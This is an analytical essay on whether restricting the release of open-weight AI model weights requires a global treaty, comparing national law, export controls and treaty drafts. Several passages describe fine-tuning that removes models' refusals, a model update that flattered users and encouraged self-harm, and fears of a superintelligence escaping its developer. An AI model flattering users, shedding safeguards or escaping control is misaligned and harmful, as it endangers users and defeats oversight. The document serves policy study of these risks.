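# Whether Governing the Release of Advanced AI Model Weights Requires an International Treaty

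## Open-weight models and why their release crosses borders

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training that determine what it does, so whoever has them can run the model, change it and pass it on. Neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies. Some people conclude from this that restricting dangerous models would work only under a global treaty. Others favour national rules, informal cooperation between states, or no restriction at all.

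### Weights, hosted access and release

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words, until the predictions are good. Training is expensive, but it produces a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

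Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and often much of the code, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source". Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, those with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch, but they rarely need to, because the weights are enough to use and adapt it.

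A closed model stays on computers run by its developer or a partner. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they never hold the weights. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the developer screen requests, check who its customers are, cut some of them off, or quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

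A government can cut off access to a hosted model with one directive to the company that runs it. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers worldwide. Once a model's weights have been released, there is no single company that a government can order to shut it off.

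A downloader can run a copy of the model in private, where nobody logs the requests. If the developer shipped a separate filter to catch harmful requests, the downloader can delete it. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal vocabulary in Thai or train it to stop refusing to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that even harmless-looking fine-tuning sometimes accidentally weakens a model's safety training without anyone noticing.

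Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It also works on hosted models, but their developers can watch for it and limit the number of requests. Someone running the model on their own machines can collect as many outputs as the hardware allows.

Developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but these are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

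### The life of one release

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, went through the usual stages in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot built it by training its July model, Kimi K3, further across several hundred fields, and offered it on its own paid service on 23 October. That day, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights were not yet open and that Moonshot had promised them by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page from the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed the model as proprietary, which was accurate at that stage.

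During those twelve days, Moonshot could have changed the model, or postponed or cancelled its release, and the Chinese authorities could have ordered any of these. Once Moonshot made the files public on Hugging Face, neither could stop the model from spreading. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported the upload on 5 November, Beijing time.

For a short time after uploading a model's weights, a developer may still be able to stop them from spreading. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Downloading them takes about an hour and a quarter on a ten-gigabit-per-second data-centre line, and half a day on a one-gigabit line. A developer who regretted the upload within minutes might delete the files before any outsider had a full set. Once someone has a full set, deleting the upload removes one source but doesn't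 affect that copy.

A released model crosses at least one border, and probably several. Hugging Face is an American company, so a Beijing firm's upload to it is already international. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that open models also spread through other channels, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and that cloud companies may keep their own copies. Neither an American order to Hugging Face nor a Chinese order to ModelScope would affect copies on the other platform.

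Other people then modify the released files. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks K3.1 Pro to about 1.4 terabytes but makes it somewhat less accurate. It is still far too large for a single consumer graphics card, as 问舟 says, but a company, university or ministry can rent machines that hold it. Smaller models run on a laptop, and those with fewer than ten billion weights made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

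Many users get their copy of an open-weight model from someone other than its developer. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the Hugging Face account with the largest share of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

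Fine-tuned descendants are even harder to track. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and that more than 60% of its models name no parent. Comparing weights can often reveal that one model descends from another, but it cannot detect distillation, which doesn't copy the original model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that licences also drift from restrictive towards permissive over successive generations of models. Developers can adapt models from other countries too. For example, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, released in Singapore for South-East Asian languages, is adapted from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

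Private use is the last stage of a model's distribution, and outsiders mostly cannot see it. A firm that downloads a model once and serves it to a hundred thousand employees counts as one download.

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing model weights is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against broad restrictions, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. It disagrees with advocates of restriction about what should be done about it.

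### Who publishes and who does not

As of late 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, from four Chinese developers. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions.

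According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 had 1.15 billion downloads against 723 million. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) gives a ministry's figure of more than 10 billion. The two counts are not comparable, because Lambert and Brand follow only about 1,500 leading language models on one platform, and the state newspaper does not explain how the ministry counted. Both are also poor guides to how many people hold a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time, because automated systems repeatedly download the same small models.

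The leading American companies sell access to their most powerful models instead of releasing the weights. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed, and Google does the same with Gemini. American companies do release some weights. OpenAI has its gpt-oss models, Google publishes the smaller Gemma family, and Nvidia and Meta also release weights, as does Mistral in France. But most of these models are not at the top of the rankings, and the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 index points in early December.

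China's pattern of open-weight releases could change. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says that government support played a substantial part in the success of the country's open-weight models, and that this support is not guaranteed to continue. Company strategies can also change. Baidu was long committed to closed models but has begun to release the weights of some of its flagship models.

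### What a state can do about it

A state has roughly four kinds of instrument for influencing releases. One is national law, which binds whoever is within the state's reach, whether the developer, the platform, the cloud company that runs a model for others, or the buyer. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), and the Treasury Secretary has called sanctions over Chinese models "on the table", according to Lawfare. The US Constitution may limit American law here, because it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) addresses this question. American law also does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no business in the United States.

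An export control is also a national rule, but it applies at the border, where it forbids sending a technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. Such controls fit publication badly because a licence normally depends on who will receive the goods and where, and a public download is available to everybody. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models and exempted published ones. The US government abandoned the rule that May. China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier models internationally, with automatic approval for open-source technology. The Chinese proposal may still matter for open releases because it would require an official decision just before the upload, when a release can still be stopped. A later government could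 then restrict these releases simply by ending the automatic approvals.

States can also make non-binding agreements, such as declarations, technical standards and informal understandings. The February 2025 AI summit in Paris ended with a declaration that had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. According to Özcan and colleagues, the declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not go into the particular problems of advanced models.

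A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. As of early December 2026, no treaty in force governs the release of model weights. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no rule on publishing weights. States are also considering binding rules on autonomous weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries formally proposed negotiations in 2027 on a protocol. That protocol would cover what armies deploy and would not restrict companies such as Moonshot from publishing model weights.

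### Three questions that run together

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay by a widely read American blogger, predicts that "the government" will ban open weights after the first serious AI-assisted attack. The essay also observes that China makes the best ones, but it doesn't address what a ban in one country would do about weights published in another. This omission is common on every side of the debate, and it obscures three separate questions.

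Whether anyone should restrict release depends on how much harm released models do, or soon will do, and on what people would lose without them. The signatories of the industry letter oppose prohibition. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Such a requirement is a kind of restriction that needs only national law.

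Whether a restriction must be international to work depends on its purpose. A procurement order that keeps DeepSeek out of federal offices can work whatever other countries decide. A rule meant to keep a capability away from criminals everywhere fails as soon as one developer anywhere releases a model that has it. For this reason, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that limits on American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. Someone who agrees with Stoica could conclude either that the rule should be worldwide or that restriction is futile.

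Even if the rule has to be international, it need not be a treaty. Two governments could pass matching laws, each on the understanding that the other will do the same. Hedlin, who rejects an American ban, hopes that the United States and China will agree to mutual safety standards for open-weight models, and these standards could be binding or non-binding. A treaty adds legal obligation and, if the parties write them in, procedures for checking on one another and settling disputes. It does not necessarily have more signatories than a non-binding agreement, since two states are enough to conclude a treaty and the non-binding Paris declaration had 64 signatories.

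## The case that only a global treaty would work

People who want a global treaty start from how easily weights cross borders. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.
2. Nobody can undo a release once an outsider has a complete copy.
3. Developers in several states can build models that are too dangerous to release.
4. Each state's law binds only the people and companies within its reach.
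5. At least one of these developers will release such a model unless some rule stops all of them.
6. So a restriction works only if it covers all of them, and only a treaty can do that.

Model weights are cheap to copy, and their release cannot be undone. National law has limited reach, although a government can still put pressure on foreign developers. Companies in several countries already release strong models, but people disagree about whether any of them can build, or will soon be able to build, a model too dangerous to release. The claim that one of them would release such a model anyway is a forecast about how companies and governments will behave.

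The premises support only one of the conclusion's two claims. They imply that a restriction must cover every capable developer if the aim is to keep a capability away from everyone who might misuse it, but not that only a treaty can provide that coverage.

### One release is enough

The economic theory of public goods fits this situation. A public good is a benefit that reaches everybody once it exists, such as clean air. Economists usually assume that contributions to it add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes goods that follow other rules. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. With a best-shot good, only the largest single contribution counts.

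The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied these categories to states. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives the eradication of polio as a weakest-link case, because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot case, because one capable country can do it for everyone. Slowing climate change falls in between, because it requires the participation of large emitters but not of small ones such as Monaco.

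Keeping a dangerous model's weights private is a weakest-link good, because the caution of five developers protects nobody if a sixth publishes. For people who see an open model as a benefit, the same facts make its release a best-shot good, because one upload supplies the whole world.

A little probability shows how much partial coverage achieves. Suppose developer *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, and that the developers decide independently. The chance that none of them does so is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ), so the chance of at least one release is

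1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

If six developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. An agreement that fully binds four of them lowers that chance to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If a single developer is determined to release, the chance is 100%, whatever the other five do.

The 10% figure is invented, and 19% a year is still a large risk. After three years it reaches 47%, the same risk that six unbound developers would create in one year. In this example, binding four of the six developers delays that level of risk by two years. The delay might be well worth having if people used it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new diseases, but it would not permanently stop the capability from spreading.

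It is also a strong assumption that developers decide independently, since they watch one another. If all six followed the same leader, the yearly chance of a release would be 10%. An agreement could also change what the two outsiders do. They would have the market for powerful open models to themselves, and if that raised their probabilities from 10% to 25% each, the yearly chance of at least one release would be 44%, only slightly lower than with no agreement. But they might feel less pressure to publish once their rivals had stopped. The formula doesn't show which effect would be larger.

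It follows that the restriction has to cover every capable developer, but not necessarily every state. If all six developers worked in two countries, those two governments could cover them. A country adds nothing by signing if nobody there can train such a model or has a copy of one.

The number of capable developers will probably grow, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train today would then take about 10²³ in four years, which far more organisations could afford. A newcomer could also avoid most of that computing by starting from weights already released. Companies can move to a country outside the agreement,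 and anyone who steals a closed model's weights could publish them. An agreement could therefore begin with a few states, but it would need a way to bring in others.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even when all developers mean well, the chance that one of them will release model weights can be high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each of several actors can do something alone that affects everyone, the actor with the most favorable view of doing it decides for all of them.

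In their model, *N* actors each consider an action whose true value is *V*. Each actor estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, a single actor wrongly goes ahead with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is the release formula with equal probabilities. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is moderately harmful, with *V* = −1. The chance that somebody goes ahead is 16% with one actor, about 50% with four and about 65% with six. The risk rises even though nobody is selfish or reckless and the errors average out to zero, because the action happens whenever the highest estimate is positive.

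A developer who understood this would be more cautious. Before publishing, it would ask how good the release is likely to be, given that everyone else with a comparable model has decided against it. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. They also suggest simpler norms, such as holding a vote and accepting the result. A developer could still think the release was a good idea and hold back.

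"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes deference to existing law as one possible norm, but points out that deferring to national law "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", because the government with the most favourable view of an action will be the one that allows it. This is probably the best theoretical support for making the rule international. Even if twenty governments all judge in good faith whether a model is safe to publish, the most permissive of them sets the policy for the other nineteen.

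The paper's historical examples are mixed. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, brought in a dozen or two rabbits from England, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb works, a secret that had been kept by all four governments thought to know it. According to the paper, it may be too early to say whether that publication was a mistake.

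An essay on the forum GreaterWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes a concession in the paper by Bostrom and colleagues that universal conformity might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues qualify the concession by saying that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies were often too conformist, so a push the other way did some good.

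Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters most for small chances of enormous harm, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. Society usually has ways to absorb individual mistakes. A chemist who wrongly thinks a molecule is promising does little damage, because later trials exist to catch side effects. On this view, the argument is strong for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic but weak for most open-weight models, whose faults people can discover and work around after release.

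The theory also assumes that everyone aims for the common good, but a company may publish weights to win customers, and a government may encourage it to gain influence abroad. Sharing test results might be enough to bring developers together if they disagree because some of them have misjudged the danger. But better information won't help much when some developers profit from release, and those developers will need a reason to comply.

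### Who wants a treaty, and on what

Most of the people who have drafted AI treaties want to stop the development of certain models, and treat release as a side issue. Scher and colleagues work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect that nobody would be able to control it and that it could cause human extinction. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries". In November 2025 they estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. They do not expect every state to sign at once, and propose that the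 two powers lead a coalition, attract most other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, and put pressure on the rest.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the same team's work, Aaron Scher (2025) argues that a treaty with gaps doesn't solve the problem because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The team likewise says in its written draft that a breakout cannot be allowed to happen "even once".

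Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, focuses more on competition. Miotti argues that companies know their systems could be extremely dangerous but cannot stop racing, and will probably continue until national or international regulation stops them. Miotti's draft treaty would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Although the treaty is mainly about training, its ban on transfer and possession would cover publishing or downloading these systems' weights.

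*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, the mildest of the three proposals. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The paper lists three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules: checking compliance will probably need cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, AI-related harms cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety.

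Two of those reasons apply equally to release. Harm from a published model can occur anywhere, and a government may hesitate to restrain its own companies while foreign ones gain users. The hardware reason applies poorly, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors might be able to find, while uploading the finished weights takes only an ordinary internet connection.

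The two kinds of treaty would also allow different things. A development treaty would forbid training the model, so there would be no weights to publish. The MIRI team's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out gpt-oss-120b, which by their figures took about five times that much compute to train. A release treaty would let OpenAI train that model and sell access to it, but not publish its weights. That might satisfy somebody who mainly fears criminals with powerful hacking tools, but it would do little for somebody who expects a superintelligence to escape from its developer before any release.

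States' motives for forgoing superintelligence also differ from their motives for restricting model releases. Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so a government that accepts this has a selfish reason not to build one. When a developer releases a model, however, its country may gain customers and influence while most of the victims live elsewhere. A release treaty would require states to give up much less than a ban on superintelligence would, but each state would have more to gain from breaking it.

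The MIRI team's plan would also no longer work as written after a dangerous release. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control the running of models as well as their training. If the weights of such a model were public, governments would have to control every computer able to run it.

### Why a treaty and not some looser agreement

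If restraint is a weakest-link good, states might need less compulsion than treaty advocates suppose. Hirshleifer showed that people undercontribute less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because anyone who holds back reduces the good for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with volunteers who chose in sequence. As the theory predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

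This is reassuring only if every participant wants the good. A developer that profits from publishing a model and doesn't believe it is dangerous has no reason to withhold it. Barrett's book has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", agreements about what states ought not to do, and non-release may fit better there than with polio. Even a common interest may not be enough. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify situations in which rational players make a catastrophe certain even though they would collectively be better off avoiding it.

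Even a government that wants to cooperate will want some assurance that others will too, since its own restraint is wasted if somebody else publishes model weights. Treaty advocates expect binding law to help provide that assurance.

The simplest argument for a treaty is reciprocity. A government that forbids its companies to publish model weights gives something up, and wants other governments to be obliged to do the same. Two countries could partly achieve this by passing matching laws, but either could repeal its law without breaking a promise to the other.

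A treaty can also set up an inspectorate. Scher doubts that countries would take one another's word about dangerous AI projects. Inspectors need a right of entry, a budget and rules for protecting secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, rests on a statute that a UN conference approved in 1956. But verification doesn't always require a new organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union made nuclear arms treaties without creating a third body to carry them out.

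A treaty can also survive a change of government, because it binds the state and a new president or prime minister inherits it. The American export rule on closed weights, an ordinary regulation, lasted only a few months. But governments can leave treaties too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let a party withdraw on twelve months' notice. Its notes mention that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no end date, yet the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

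Withdrawal would be especially damaging to a treaty that restricted only release. Companies could lawfully train dangerous models for years, then publish all of them on the day their government's withdrawal took effect. The If Anyone Builds It draft, which restricts development, would require a departing state to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips during the notice period.

Making an agreement legally binding doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds that international law on nuclear weapons and climate change is usually inadequate because the institutions often have no clear means of making states comply. Anomaly's review compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Both were legally binding, but Montreal worked much better. Barrett's explanation is that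 Montreal imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out or failed to comply, whereas Kyoto's limits applied only to 38 wealthy countries and gave the rest a reason to free ride. Anomaly adds that the ozone-depleting chemicals had cheap substitutes. On either explanation, the difference came from costs and incentives.

A treaty does not guarantee that every country will join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. A nuclear treaty can still be useful with four countries outside it, but a treaty on releasing model weights would fail to contain a model if even one country outside it published the weights.

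If a treaty takes effect only once everyone has joined, any one state can block it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something good. If six states must all ratify, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the treaty has a 47% chance of failing. Letting it start with fewer members avoids the veto but leaves some developers uncovered, at least at first.

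States could also try for full coverage without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, giving outsiders a reason to join, much as Montreal's sanctions did. A purely voluntary halt has also worked at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and the moratorium held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. But the microbiologists shared a profession and a country, and their moratorium lasted less than a year. Rival governments would have to restrain their companies for much longer, through several elections, so treaty advocates don't want to rely on goodwill.

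## What a treaty on model release would have to cover

The treaty drafts from the MIRI team, Miotti, and Scholefield and colleagues mainly cover training. A treaty on release would need some of their clauses and several that they lack. Because treaties bind states, governments would have to pass and enforce laws against whatever the treaty forbids. Courts in different countries would have to apply those laws in roughly the same way, so the treaty's definitions would matter a great deal.

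| | MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Compute cap (Miotti) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ when continuing from an existing model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed ban, but safety institutes can have a project paused |
| Training under supervision | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above a line that the institutes would set |
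| Supervisor | A technical body under a US-Chinese council | National governments, later an international agency | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Publishing weights | No separate rule | Falls under a ban on transfer above 10²⁴ FLOP | No separate rule |

### Which models

Drafters could define a restricted model by the amount of computing used to train it, by its number of parameters (another word for weights), or by what it can do in tests.

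Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, in the training. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, hence the 6. The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only a small part of the network.

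Training a hypothetical model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty that restricted models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover this model, which is below that threshold by a factor of about eleven, but a treaty that restricted models with more than 2 trillion parameters would. If all its parameters were active, training on the same number of tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both treaties would cover it.

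Compute thresholds already exist in national and EU law. According to Scholefield and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 order required reports on training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU AI Act presumes extra risk above 10²⁵. The hypothetical model, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls just short of the EU threshold. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training or later rounds as well. If later training added a fifth to the total, counting it would put the model over the threshold, at 1.08 × 10²⁵. China's proposed approval rule for frontier models also depends on where officials set the threshold.

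Any compute threshold weakens steadily as algorithms improve. By the MIRI team's figures, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

Distillation is a more direct way to get around the line. Suppose the invented model writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a smaller model with 10 billion active parameters on them. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, because the large model only has to run, and training the small one takes another 1.2 × 10²³. The total is less than 4% of the compute used to train the large model. The small model probably won't match the large one at everything, but it may match it at the dangerous skill the developer chose to copy.

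Parameter counts suit a treaty on release better than a treaty on training, because an official holding the finished file can count its parameters in minutes. The official would also need the number of training tokens to estimate compute from that count, and usually has to trust the developer for it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues, prefer compute because officials can monitor it more easily, which is true while a model is being trained in a data centre.

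Parameter count is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Small models keep improving, and a large one may perform poorly. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and they treat size only as a rough guide to ability. Under a 2-trillion-parameter limit, a developer could also cut a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, probably with little loss of ability, and publish it lawfully.

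Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure the actual concern. The MIRI team would prefer a limit based on capability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This problem mostly doesn't apply to a rule on release, because the model already exists when somebody asks to publish it, and testers can examine it for as long as necessary.

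But the tests are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher they discuss, points out that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge may not be dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon.

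Testers for a release treaty would also have to examine the model as a criminal might use it, after fine-tuning has removed its refusals and with whatever software tools people can attach to it. Scher and colleagues warn that somebody may later discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better. A hosted model's developer could respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but the testers of an open-weight model have to leave a margin for such discoveries in advance.

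The most workable definition probably combines compute with testing. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter" for picking out models that need a closer look. A release treaty could set that filter low, for example at 10²⁴ FLOP, and make permission to publish depend on test results. Such a treaty would require testing of the invented model, which a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss, and would still permit its release if the tests went well. The filter would need a second trigger for small distilled models, such as a high score on a short public test.

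### Which acts

A treaty that banned only publication would still let a developer send the weights privately to a thousand customers, any of whom could post the file. The treaty would therefore have to cover any transfer of a copy. It would also have to list the transfers it allows, because developers routinely place copies with cloud companies and foreign subsidiaries, and a testing institute may need one too.

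The treaty would have to distinguish between two kinds of hosting. Hugging Face stores files for other people to download, which spreads copies, while a cloud company that runs a model for its customers doesn't give them the weights. The treaty would need to forbid storing restricted files for download, but it could allow companies to run restricted models under supervision. It might still forbid them to run a model that somebody had published illegally, so that nobody could profit from the illegal release.

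A treaty would also need a clause on theft, partly because a government could arrange a release and call it a theft. Nobody can promise that a thief will never succeed, so the clause would have to oblige parties to make developers protect their weights with required security measures. The conditional treaty comes closest to this, because it would have independent auditors check the security of every developer above the compute line. That gives it a provision against accidental release, but it has no specific provision against deliberate release.

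The MIRI team's drafts restrict the publication of research more explicitly than the publication of weights. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would forbid parties from sharing banned research, including by publishing, hosting or teaching it. The international agency could ban, among other things, research on more efficient ways to train frontier models and on training methods suited to consumer hardware. The article might apply to a technical report released with a model, but it does not mention the weights. The team's later version narrows the restriction to research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

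### Copies and descendants

If a treaty restricted only the exact weights a developer trained, anyone could change a few of them and publish the result. Drafters could solve this by extending the restriction to every model whose weights derive from a restricted one. Fine-tuned and compressed versions would then be restricted without a new assessment. A developer who believed a derived model was harmless, perhaps because it had lost most of its abilities, could ask for a test.

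The clause would also have to cover incomplete files. A company could fine-tune a public model until it becomes dangerous, then publish only the differences between the old weights and the new ones. The differences are useless alone, but anyone with the public model could add them to its weights and recover the dangerous model. Several people could also each publish one part of a restricted model. A sensible definition of "weights" would therefore include any data from which a person could easily reconstruct them.

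Distilled models don't fit this scheme, because they copy another model's behaviour but not its weights. The treaty could count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's, which would put the example's small model above 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost every new model has learned something from a powerful one. A strict rule would restrict nearly all of them, and a looser one would need evidence of how much of the training text came from each source.

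The MIRI agreement would give inspectors some of that evidence. Developers would have to provide their training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP, which includes the small model in the example, at 1.2 × 10²³. A treaty limited to release would have no inspectors during training. Its officials would first see the distilled model when somebody asked to publish it, and could only test what it does.

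### Weights that are already public

No treaty can recall files that people have already downloaded, and most people proposing one accept this. Özcan and colleagues would not require developers to withdraw existing models, many of which may be low-risk. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those with public weights, but feasible to stop large modifications. They therefore set the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for training that continues from an existing model.

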